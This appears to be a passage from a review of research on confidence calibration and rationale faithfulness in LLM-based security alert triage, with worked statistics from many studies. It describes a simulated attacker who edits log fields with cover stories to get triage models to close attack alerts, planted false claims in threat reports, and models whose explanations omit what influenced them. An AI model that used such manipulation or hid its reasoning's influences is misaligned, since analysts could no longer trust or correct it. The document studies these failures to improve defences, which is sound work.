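*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested whether models can tell when their own code is insecure. The models judged programs they had just written, not alerts as in triage, but the study is useful here because it compares four ways of getting a confidence score on the same security task. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 36,000 programs for 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit a particular vulnerability. A program counted as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted the exploits. Between 5% and 17% of the programs met that standard, depending on the model and settings.

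Each model gave a probability in a separate call after writing the code. The ECE was 0.46 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 to 0.42 for Qwen and 0.25 to 0.26 for Gemini, and almost all the error was overconfidence. The paper also reports lower figures, apparently for the same tasks, of about 0.41, 0.24 and 0.16 respectively.

Token probabilities did much worse, with an ECE of about 0.80 for both models that exposed them. They measure how predictable the code is, and insecure code can be very predictable.

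Sampling 20 programs per task gave an expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero, but this result is uninformative because the researchers calculated confidence from the test results themselves. They gave all 20 programs for a task the same confidence, equal to the share that passed the security tests.

The remaining method has the model list possible vulnerabilities before it gives a confidence score. GPT-4o-mini's ECE was 0.55 at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and fell below 0.10 at the highest temperatures. The model had become less confident overall, but it showed no sign of being able to separate its secure programs from its insecure ones. Its Brier score at the highest temperature was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 that a constant confidence of 12% would have scored.

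Siddiq and colleagues also report that 33.9% of all GPT-4o-mini programs were insecure although the model had given them at least 80% confidence. They treat this figure as the error rate among confident answers, but that rate must be much higher. Only about 14% of the programs were secure, so even if all of those had received at least 80%, about 70% of the confident answers would have been wrong.

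Confidence matched results even less closely on 125 fixes to real software projects in four languages, where the ECE averaged 0.70 to 0.73. Part of the increase came from patches that did not build, which were counted as insecure. Among patches that did build, the ECE was still 0.50 to 0.52.

### Closing alerts in a simulated network

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested triage directly in a simulated company with 200 employees and 35 log sources, modeled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation hides attacks among legitimate activity that resembles them. Detection software combines weak signals into alerts, and a language model receives each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. The model returns a verdict, a stated confidence and the events it relied on. A benign verdict with at least 70% confidence closes the alert.

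In a two-day run, the queue held 49 false alarms and 59 alerts that showed the model part of an attack. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 each closed about 90% of the false alarms. Flash-Lite also closed 31 of the 59 attack alerts, and Gemini 4 closed 21. One attack can raise several alerts, so the number of attacks that disappeared from the queue altogether matters more. Flash-Lite had 17 such attacks out of the 39 detected, and Gemini 4 had 12. Every event the models cited was in the alert, so the errors came from how they interpreted the evidence.

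Canale recorded stated confidence. The two Gemini models had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18, but the paper doesn't make clear which model had which score. Stating 50% confidence every time would also give a score of 0.25.

Under a stricter rule, Canale let Flash-Lite close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detection software's own risk score was below 0.9. Flash-Lite still closed 17 alerts about real attacks, along with about 38 false alarms, so its decisions to close were right about 69% of the time, despite the stated confidence of at least 90%.

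More than half of the alerts in this simulation came from attacks, a far larger share than a normal SOC would see. If Flash-Lite closed attacks and harmless alerts at the same rates as in the simulation, then in a SOC with 20 attacks per 1,000 alerts it would close about 760 harmless alerts and 6 of the 20 attacks. More than 99% of its closing verdicts would be right, so its confidence would look too low despite the missed attacks.

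### Real alerts and a trained calibrator

Khanna and colleagues used real alerts from Windows machines, labeled by human analysts. The last of their four stages was a calibrator, which reads the classifier's reasoning and estimates whether its label is right.

An automatic prompt search that optimized only for accuracy reached 87.5%, but its prompt was full of fixed numerical cut-offs and produced explanations that were of no use to analysts. The researchers therefore penalized such prompts, and with that penalty the search raised accuracy from a starting point of 62.0% to 72.0%. They then trained the model on its own reasoning for alerts it had labeled correctly. For alerts it had mislabeled, they gave it the right label and had it write reasoning that led to that label. Another model discarded any reasoning that did not read like independent analysis.

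The researchers then trained the classifier with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct label. This brought accuracy on validation data to 87.7%, about the same as with the crude prompt. To train the calibrator, they had the classifier label each of 388,336 training alerts four times, and the calibrator learned to predict which labels were correct.

The training alerts came from eight weeks, the validation alerts from the next two and the test alerts from the week after. The classifier was right on 82.6% of the test alerts. To assess confidence, Khanna and colleagues measured how many alerts the system could handle at a precision analysts accept. They chose the confidence cut-off that gave benign verdicts 98% precision on the validation data. With that cut-off, the system could close 64.8% of the benign alerts in the test week, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to give a label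 without reasoning. At the cut-off for 99% precision on malicious verdicts, the system caught 53.0% of the malicious alerts, compared with 34.7% for the label-only model.

The comparison on benign alerts overstates the new system's advantage, because its precision fell to 90.8% in the test week, while the simpler model's was 98.3%. For every 1,000 benign alerts, the new system would close about 430 more of them than the simpler model, but it would also close about 62 more malicious alerts. That saves roughly eight checks for each additional malicious alert closed unread. A stricter cut-off would have closed fewer alerts, but more safely. Comparing the two systems at equal precision on the test data would show how much of the advantage remains.

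General-purpose models without this training did poorly. On 1,000 of the test alerts, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 66.6% of the time, and only 54.1% of its benign verdicts were right. Its precision and recall imply that about 61% of the 1,000 alerts were malicious. Its benign verdicts would be right far more often in a SOC where attacks are rarer.

### Recalibrating a confidence score

Post-hoc recalibration corrects confidence scores without changing the model. A team collects verdicts with known outcomes, on alerts the model did not see in training, and fits a curve that converts each raw score into the accuracy observed around that score. The team checks the curve on data not used to fit it before relying on it to convert new scores. Siddiq and colleagues, for instance, used 50 tasks for fitting and the other 50 for testing.

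There are several ways to draw the curve. Platt scaling uses log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides the log odds by one number, $T$, without adding a constant. With $T = 2$, a stated 95% becomes 81% and a stated 99% becomes 91%. Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If verdicts at 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, and an equal number at 85% confidence are right 66% of the time, it merges the two groups and gives both 68%.

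None of these methods adds information about individual alerts. Temperature scaling keeps all verdicts in the same order, as does Platt scaling when $a$ is positive, so AUROC does not change. Isotonic regression can only keep the order or create ties. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Canale trained on past alerts, gave 90% confidence on every answer because every training example had contained that figure. Recalibration could replace 90% with a more accurate constant, but the analyst still wouldn't know which verdicts to check. The calibrator that Khanna and colleagues built can change the order because it reads the alert and the reasoning again.

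### Setting the cut-off by cost

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated a cost-based cut-off for escalating alerts on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labeled network traffic. They used two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, and did not test language models or involve analysts. They assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so escalating an alert has the lower expected cost when its attack probability is above 1/11, or about 0.09. They compared this cut-off, applied to recalibrated probabilities, with cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 applied to the raw probabilities.

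| Classifier | Escalate at | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5, raw | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | 0.7, raw | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 0.09, recalibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 0.5, raw | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 0.7, raw | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
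| Random forest | 0.09, recalibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir present the three rules as displays that an analyst might see, but nobody in the study looked at one. The 0.7 rule represents analysts who trust raw confidence too much, which is only an assumption about how people would behave. For the random forest, this rule even had a slightly lower cost than the 0.5 rule.

The savings also don't show how much recalibration contributes, because the lowest-cost rule changes both the probabilities and the cut-off, and a much lower cut-off would reduce missed attacks without any recalibration. The rule's safeguard for escalating uncertain alerts can't have had any effect, since it applies only to probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, far above the 0.09 cut-off. The simulation does show how much a default cut-off of 0.5 can raise total cost when misses cost more than false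 alarms. What analysts would do with the displays is still unknown, because the authors have not run their planned study with 40 participants.

### When the data changes

A recalibration curve reflects the data used to fit it. If attacks become rarer or more common, one can correct for the change by multiplying the odds of an attack by the new ratio of attacks to harmless alerts and dividing by the old ratio. This correction lowered the 95% malicious verdict in the earlier example to 28%. It works only if attacks and harmless alerts each still look as they did in the original data.

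That can stop being true within weeks. The test alerts in the CrowdStrike study came directly after the validation alerts, yet the precision of confident benign verdicts was 7.2 points lower on them. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to a 4.4-point drop in the classifier's accuracy. The model that gave labels without reasoning lost only 0.6 points of precision, so the calibrator's richer information also made it more sensitive to change. Precision on confident malicious verdicts fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%.

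A cut-off can produce more false alarms than intended even when the ranking stays almost perfect, so a team that monitors only the ranking can miss the problem. Canale trained a conventional malware classifier on three months of files and tracked its performance for another eleven. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranked malware above harmless files, never fell below 0.9986. But the cut-off meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, about six times the intended rate.

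Qian found the same pattern on 30 newer threat reports, where ranking by repetition still improved precision in all six combinations of model and item, but the old cut-offs no longer worked. Resetting the cut-offs by percentile, for example to keep the top 30% of the new scores, needs no labels. This restored the results for attack techniques and, less fully, for groups and vulnerabilities.

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested larger shifts between training and test data. It covered guardrails, which are models that screen the text people send to AI services for attacks and harmful content, so it also isn't a study of SOC triage. The researchers trained separate models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was right, using 12 datasets at a time and testing on a thirteenth. The best calibrated of these models gave probabilities that were about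 20 percentage points off on average (ECE 0.206), but it usually scored right decisions higher than wrong ones (AUROC 0.78).

With the best ranking for each guardrail, Faulkner and colleagues could accept the highest-scoring 24% to 36% of decisions at an error rate of 10%. However, they needed the correct answers to find the cut-off, so a team with unlabeled data would not know where to set it. They also fitted recalibration curves on the known datasets and applied them unchanged to the unseen one. They published calibration errors only for the raw probabilities, so it is unclear whether the curves helped.

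New types of attack are even harder. Canale left ten of the attack types out of the small Qwen model's training and then tested the model on them. It wrongly closed 36% of alerts from the new types and 11% from familiar ones, always at a stated confidence of 90%. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed more of the new-type alerts in all six runs, between 43% and 86%.

Canale suspects that the reward caused the rise in wrongful closures. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and closing an attack lost 1, while sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point and sending a false alarm earned nothing. For an alert with attack probability $p$, closing earns $1 - 2p$ on average and review earns $0.5p$, so closing scores higher whenever $p$ is below 40%. By the checking rule, a SOC that considers a miss as bad as 500 checks would want a review once $p$ reaches 0.2%. Canale's explanation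 is hard to test because a model that always says 90% doesn't reveal what probability it assigns to an attack. More training on labeled examples instead cut wrongful closures to 13% for new types and 2% for familiar ones.

The usual remedy for drift is to refit the curve on recent data, which Khanna and colleagues recommend doing regularly. But a SOC that closes confident benign verdicts without review collects no labels for them, and these are the verdicts where an unnoticed error does the most harm. The SOC therefore has to keep sending a random sample of them to analysts, and the sample must be large if errors are rare.

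### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can deliberately change the data. Qian added a false sentence to each of 45 threat reports, stating that the attackers had exploited a made-up vulnerability. DeepSeek accepted the claim in 96% of cases and GLM in 100%. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that sees only the report cannot detect that one sentence in it is false. When the sentence instead described the vulnerability as unrelated to the case, DeepSeek still linked it to the attack 27% of the time and GLM 4.5%, which is harder to excuse.

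The models stated about the same confidence for false vulnerabilities as for true ones, and they repeated the false ones in 89% of samples. A score based on repetition measures how strongly the text leads the model to an answer, so an attacker who can write some of the text can influence the score.

Security logs are full of text that attackers write, such as file paths, command lines and the reasons they enter for an access request. Canale had a small language model play an attacker who could edit only those fields, saw only the triage verdict and could try again. The attacker succeeded with cover stories, such as a file path suggesting that a debugger was there for an approved emergency fix, but almost never with simple instructions to classify the alert as benign.

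Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases before any tampering. The attacker got 22% of the rest closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. When closing a case required 90% confidence and a low risk score, the attacker still got 30% closed. The attacker had less success with Gemini 4, which closed 4 of 28 cases before tampering and 17% of the rest after one attempt. Three more attempts got no more cases closed, and the stricter rule reduced the 17% to 8%.

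The best protection in the simulation did not depend on stated confidence. In Canale's complete system, alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and better detection software spread the evidence of each attack over several alerts. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 hid none of the other 25, although it hid 4 of 23 in three new simulations. The adaptive attacker targeted seven attacks in this system and twice got Gemini 4 to close the alert. Both attacks reached an analyst through another alert that the attacker could not edit.

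## Whether a rationale reflects the investigation behind the verdict

A convincing rationale is a reason to trust a verdict only if wrong verdicts tend to come with less convincing ones. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the share of right verdicts with a convincing rationale divided by the share of wrong verdicts with one. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who reads a convincing rationale should multiply the odds that the verdict is right by that ratio:

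$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its rationales look convincing for 95% of right verdicts and 85% of wrong ones. A convincing rationale multiplies the odds that a verdict is right by 95/85, or about 1.12. This raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the probability from 90% to about 91%. An unconvincing rationale is more informative, because it lowers the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. But only 60 of every 1,000 verdicts would have an unconvincing rationale, and those 60 would include only 15 of the 100 wrong verdicts.

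Closing alerts safely requires a much higher ratio. If benign verdicts are right 98% of the time and one missed attack is as bad as 500 checks, the analyst can leave a verdict unchecked only if it is at least 99.8% likely to be right. A convincing rationale must therefore raise the odds that the verdict is right from 49 to 1 to 499 to 1, which means it must be about 10 times as common among right verdicts as among wrong ones. If 95% of right verdicts have convincing rationales, no more than about 9% of wrong ones can.

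There are reasons to expect a much lower ratio. The same model usually produces the verdict and the rationale, so if it misreads the evidence, the rationale will repeat the misreading. Good writing can also make a verdict more convincing whether or not it is right. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) drew up criteria for SOC reports from public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. The criteria include how persuasive the conclusion is, along with accuracy and explicit assumptions.

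Measuring the ratio also requires rationales for wrong verdicts. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) graded explanations against descriptions of the real attacks, with average scores from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5. It graded only explanations of activity that the models had correctly identified as malicious, so we don't know how good the explanations for false alarms would have looked.

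### Rationales that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision when it makes the answer easier to verify. Their example is a program that judges whether a maze has a route to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" must either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and notice if it runs through a wall. Fok and Weld list 29 earlier comparisons. Explanations clearly helped people and AI do better together than either did alone in only five of them, the same five in which the explanation allowed verification. But Fok and Weld classified the comparisons themselves after the results were known, so the list is not an independent test of their claim.

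Their argument is compatible with the likelihood ratio. If a rationale quotes a log entry, an analyst who looks it up is more likely to catch a wrong verdict, which raises the ratio. The check also takes less time. If the quoted entry cuts an hour-long check to a minute and the check is just as reliable, the minimum chance of error that justifies checking falls from 0.2% to about 0.003%, so even a verdict at 99.9% confidence is worth checking.

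A valid route shows that the maze can be solved, but a route that runs through a wall doesn't show that no other route exists. Similarly, a malicious verdict can be based on a specific command or download, while a benign verdict often rests on having found nothing. This matters because benign verdicts are the ones that close alerts. Some benign verdicts are based on evidence an analyst can check, such as evidence that the suspicious traffic came from the company's own vulnerability scanner.

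Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. That is reasonable when a rationale leads the analyst to a log entry that settles the case, because the entry settles it whether or not the model relied on it. But when the analyst can't check the evidence, they can rely only on the rationale's account of what the agent searched for and found.

### Testing whether a rationale is faithful

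A rationale is faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the verdict. A faithful rationale can still support a wrong verdict. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that explanations people find convincing may not be faithful.

Researchers usually can't observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. They might add a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favors B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor. According to *MARS* (2026), a paper on malware analysis, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can omit such influences. Lanham and colleagues instead altered the model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changed, and found that reliance on the reasoning varied by task and model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*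 (2024) also found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

A reasoning model's "thinking" text can include information that its visible answer leaves out. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of these cases, in both the thinking and the visible answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The thinking-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. An analyst who sees only the final rationale would often miss such an influence.

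These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords, and some were common words, such as "source" and "pattern", that are more likely to appear by chance in a long thinking text. Some models may also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint.

In triage, most of the evidence comes from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open-weight models questions along with signs of the user's views, such as emails suggesting a political position. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. For all 15 models, when an answer followed the user's views, the decision to do so appeared in the reasoning less often if the signs came from a tool. The decision also appeared less often when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material instead of reading a summary.

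Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information had mixed effects on the gap between how openly they mentioned cues from tools and cues in the user's message. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because they became less open about cues in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Luna read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been adapted to the user's views. Its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning included. Adding the reasoning raised it by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and made no detectable difference for cues from tools. The cues in this study were personal preferences, so the results may not carry over to ordinary log entries. The nearest equivalent in triage may be the cover stories that Canale's simulated attacker wrote into log fields.

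### Evidence in favor of rationales

Planted cues are a narrow test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judged from a short patient profile whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

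$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.30. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations raised accuracy more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that explanations contain information about how a model decides.

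However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

A more direct test is to change the evidence and run the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma misstated the range of a function in some code. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The paper also cites a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions, so results with planted hints may not apply widely.

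A SOC could test a sample of its own rationales by editing the evidence in this way. If a rationale attributes the verdict to VirusTotal detections, the SOC could delete them and run the agent several times. If the verdict stays the same every time, the detections were probably not decisive. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about $1 to $2 each in model use, so testing a sample would be affordable.

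*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports a related test on alerts from industrial equipment. The model's decision stayed the same in 95.64% of cases when it was given only the evidence its explanation had cited. The cited evidence was therefore usually enough to produce the verdict, but evidence that leads the model to a wrong verdict can also pass this test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025), models whose explanations matched their predictions well often did poorly at identifying phishing emails.

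*MARS* makes part of the explanation faithful by design. The language model generates claims about a file, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed rule outside the model calculates the malware score from them. An analyst can repeat the calculation and see which claims produced the score, though the claims may still be wrong.

### Searches that return nothing

In triage, the investigation behind a rationale needs to support the verdict. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, recorded every search that agents made on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave each agent one alert and tools to search the surrounding logs. They ran GPT-4.1 in five setups, from a single pass with up to three searches to longer investigations that ended with the agent reviewing its own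 decision. In every setup, the agents dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

Depending on the setup, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one search that returned no records. The agents were far more likely to dismiss an attack when all of their searches came back empty, as the figures for three of the setups show.

| Setup | Attacks dismissed when no search returned records | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
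|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| Each search guided by the last result | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Investigation followed by self-review | 96.2% | 37.6% |

Across the five setups, the agents investigated harmless alerts 5,110 times and attack alerts 1,125 times. They dismissed the alert without having retrieved any records in 937 of the harmless cases (18.3%) and 211 of the attack cases (18.8%). The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so such a dismissal barely changed the odds that an alert was harmless. About 82% of these dismissals were right, which matches the share of harmless cases overall. A rationale stating that the agent searched the logs and found nothing suspicious would have been accurate in all 1,148 cases, but it would not have helped a reader tell the attacks from the harmless alerts.

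The agents also put no more work into closing an alert than into escalating it. Four of the five setups retrieved fewer records before a dismissal, even though no one may look at the alert again. Self-review did not help either. In one setup, the agents changed 95 decisions on review, 79 of which had been right, and made 74 of the changes without retrieving any new records.

### What the redesigned agent changed

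Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. A Strategist gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, citing the records that support it. An Adversary receives the evidence and the verdict, but not the Strategist's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A Judge decides or asks for more evidence, and needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to escalate it. A shared record shows whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run.

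On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier setups. It retrieved at least one record before every decision on an attack alert. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The improvement is large, but the test was easy in one respect. Two detection rules, both for web-server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA did, with no false alarms. AIDA's instructions also tell the agents that, for scanning activity, the alert's content may be the only evidence.

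The instructions may have mattered more than the debate. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the complete system (92.6%) but raised about five false alarms instead of one. In a second simulated network, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts. In the case it missed, it searched the logs for a web address and found only the original alert, because the address appeared nowhere else. All three roles agreed to dismiss the alert.

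The Adversary also rates the strength of its own objections from 0 to 1. In the main test, it rated them at 0.8 or more in 31 cases where the Strategist had wrongly called a harmless alert an attack, and the Judge corrected all 31. The rating was never above 0.2 for AIDA's 19 remaining errors, so an analyst who read the objections would have had no warning of any of them.

### An alert with a missing log

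A search can return nothing because the event never happened or because it wasn't logged. Suppose a laptop triggers an alert by running a script that contains an outside address. The agent searches the firewall log for traffic from the laptop to that address and gets no records. It writes "no connection found" and calls the alert benign.

Before the search, the probability that the script was harmless was 90%. Assume that a harmless script would never contact the address and a malicious one would do so 90% of the time. If the log is complete, the search finds nothing for every harmless script and for 10% of malicious ones. Finding nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the script being harmless, which raises the odds from 9:1 to 90:1 and the probability to 98.9%.

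But the laptop was on a home network that day, so its traffic never passed through the company's firewall. The search would have found nothing whether or not the script was harmless. The ratio is 1, so the probability is still 90%. The SOC could close the alert in the first case but not in the second, by the 98% standard that satisfied Khanna and colleagues' analysts. Yet the rationale in both cases is "no connection found", which accurately describes the search.

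If the analyst knows only that 20% of laptops are away from the office, the chance of an empty search for a malicious script is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 28%. The ratio is then about 3.6 and the probability 97%, too low to close the alert by that standard.

One more query, counting all firewall records from that laptop in the same hour, would resolve most of the doubt. If there are hundreds, the absence of a connection is some evidence that none was made, but if there are none, the log can't be used to settle the question. A useful rationale would therefore name the log and the time period, and give that count.

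AIDA's shared record would not reveal this problem by itself. It separates empty results from failed searches, but a search of a log that lacks the laptop's traffic runs normally, so its result counts as empty. AIDA does instruct its agents to try other searches and not to treat an empty result as proof that an alert is benign, which would help.

### Errors in writing up the evidence

A rationale can be wrong even when the investigation was sound. In *eX-NIDS* (2025), a study of explanations for network alerts, GPT-4 and Llama 3 sometimes cited values that differed from the input or did not appear in it. Software can catch many of these errors by comparing each quoted value with the original record. Misinterpretations of real evidence, like those the models made in Canale's simulation, are harder to catch.

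Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested how accurately a model summarizes an investigation that people have already completed. The study involved 18 Google security analysts and 50 closed incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized each incident from the investigators' notes. Analysts then read the incident record and compared the model's summary with the original human-written one, without being told which was which.

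The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They pointed out factual errors in the model's summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and in the human summary in 9 (4%). They also pointed out missing details in the model's summary in 73 comparisons (35%). These are shares of comparisons, not of summaries, because several analysts reviewed the same incident. The model dates from 2024, so current error rates may be much lower.

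One error closely resembles the missing-log case. A summary stated that the team had closed a ticket because no action was needed, but the reason in the closing note was a lack of supporting data. Another summary implied that the security software had blocked malware before it ran, although the first stage had already run. Both sentences read well, and a reader would have to open the ticket to find the mistake.

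The summaries were more useful as drafts. Later in the study, analysts corrected the model's text, and two colleagues compared the results with the original human summaries. They preferred the corrected drafts in 116 cases (77%) and the human summaries in 17 (11%). The analysts who made the corrections had access to the full record, which a tier-1 analyst with a long queue may not have time to read.

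### How well analysts justify their own verdicts

Human analysts often struggle to justify verdicts too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave six cases from a European SOC to 12 of its analysts. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat and to explain why, using their usual tools but no AI.

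The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but they gave a correct explanation in only 22 of those 60 (37%). In one case, 11 analysts recognized harmless developer activity, but only one explained it properly. More experienced or more confident analysts did not reliably give better explanations. Many analysts said information was missing, though nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's database of devices.

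The researchers graded strictly. They rejected "everything is normal" as an explanation for a false alarm, and they rejected the statement that security software had flagged a file as malicious, because it would fit any such alert. Time pressure may also have shortened the answers. The paper classifies one of the six cases as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true alarm, so the number of correct verdicts is somewhat uncertain.

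A poor explanation from an analyst is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is wrong. The study can't show how weak, because the researchers counted an explanation as correct only if the verdict was also correct. The analysts' explanations were best when one record was enough to decide the verdict. All 12 analysts recognized a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight explained it correctly, using details such as the scanner's entry in the device database.

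## Experiments on how people use confidence figures and hedged wording

An accurate confidence score is useful only if the reader acts on it sensibly. Most experiments on this have recruited people with no special expertise, who used a model's help to answer medical or trivia questions, guess incomes or identify cities. The results are good evidence of how ordinary readers respond to a number or a hedge, but weaker evidence about analysts, because the participants usually had few ways to check an answer and lost little by being wrong. The models were also wrong much more often than a SOC would accept.

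An experiment can measure how much people rely on the model, whether they rely on it in the right cases, and how accurate their final decisions are. These measures don't always change together.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right from its explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from token probabilities but did not show it to the participants. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

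| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given the models' default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities distinguished them fairly well, so the explanations did not convey useful information about which answers were likely to be right.

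Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may exaggerate this overestimate, because the researchers included extra questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of the full set but only 55% of the selected questions, so a reader with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The selection doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

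A second experiment varied the length of the explanations independently of whether the answer was right, so length was not evidence of correctness (its likelihood ratio was 1). For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them find the errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

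### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The same experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and readers were more confident when the explanations sounded surer. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the two happened to match, such as those where a reader saw "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In these judgments, readers' estimates were better calibrated for all three models, and AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 (last column of the table).

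These figures are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than the 0.589 with default explanations. No participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to give such wording more weight.

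Final accuracy did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped participants see which answers to doubt, but they did not know enough to find better ones.

### When the person and the model err on the same cases

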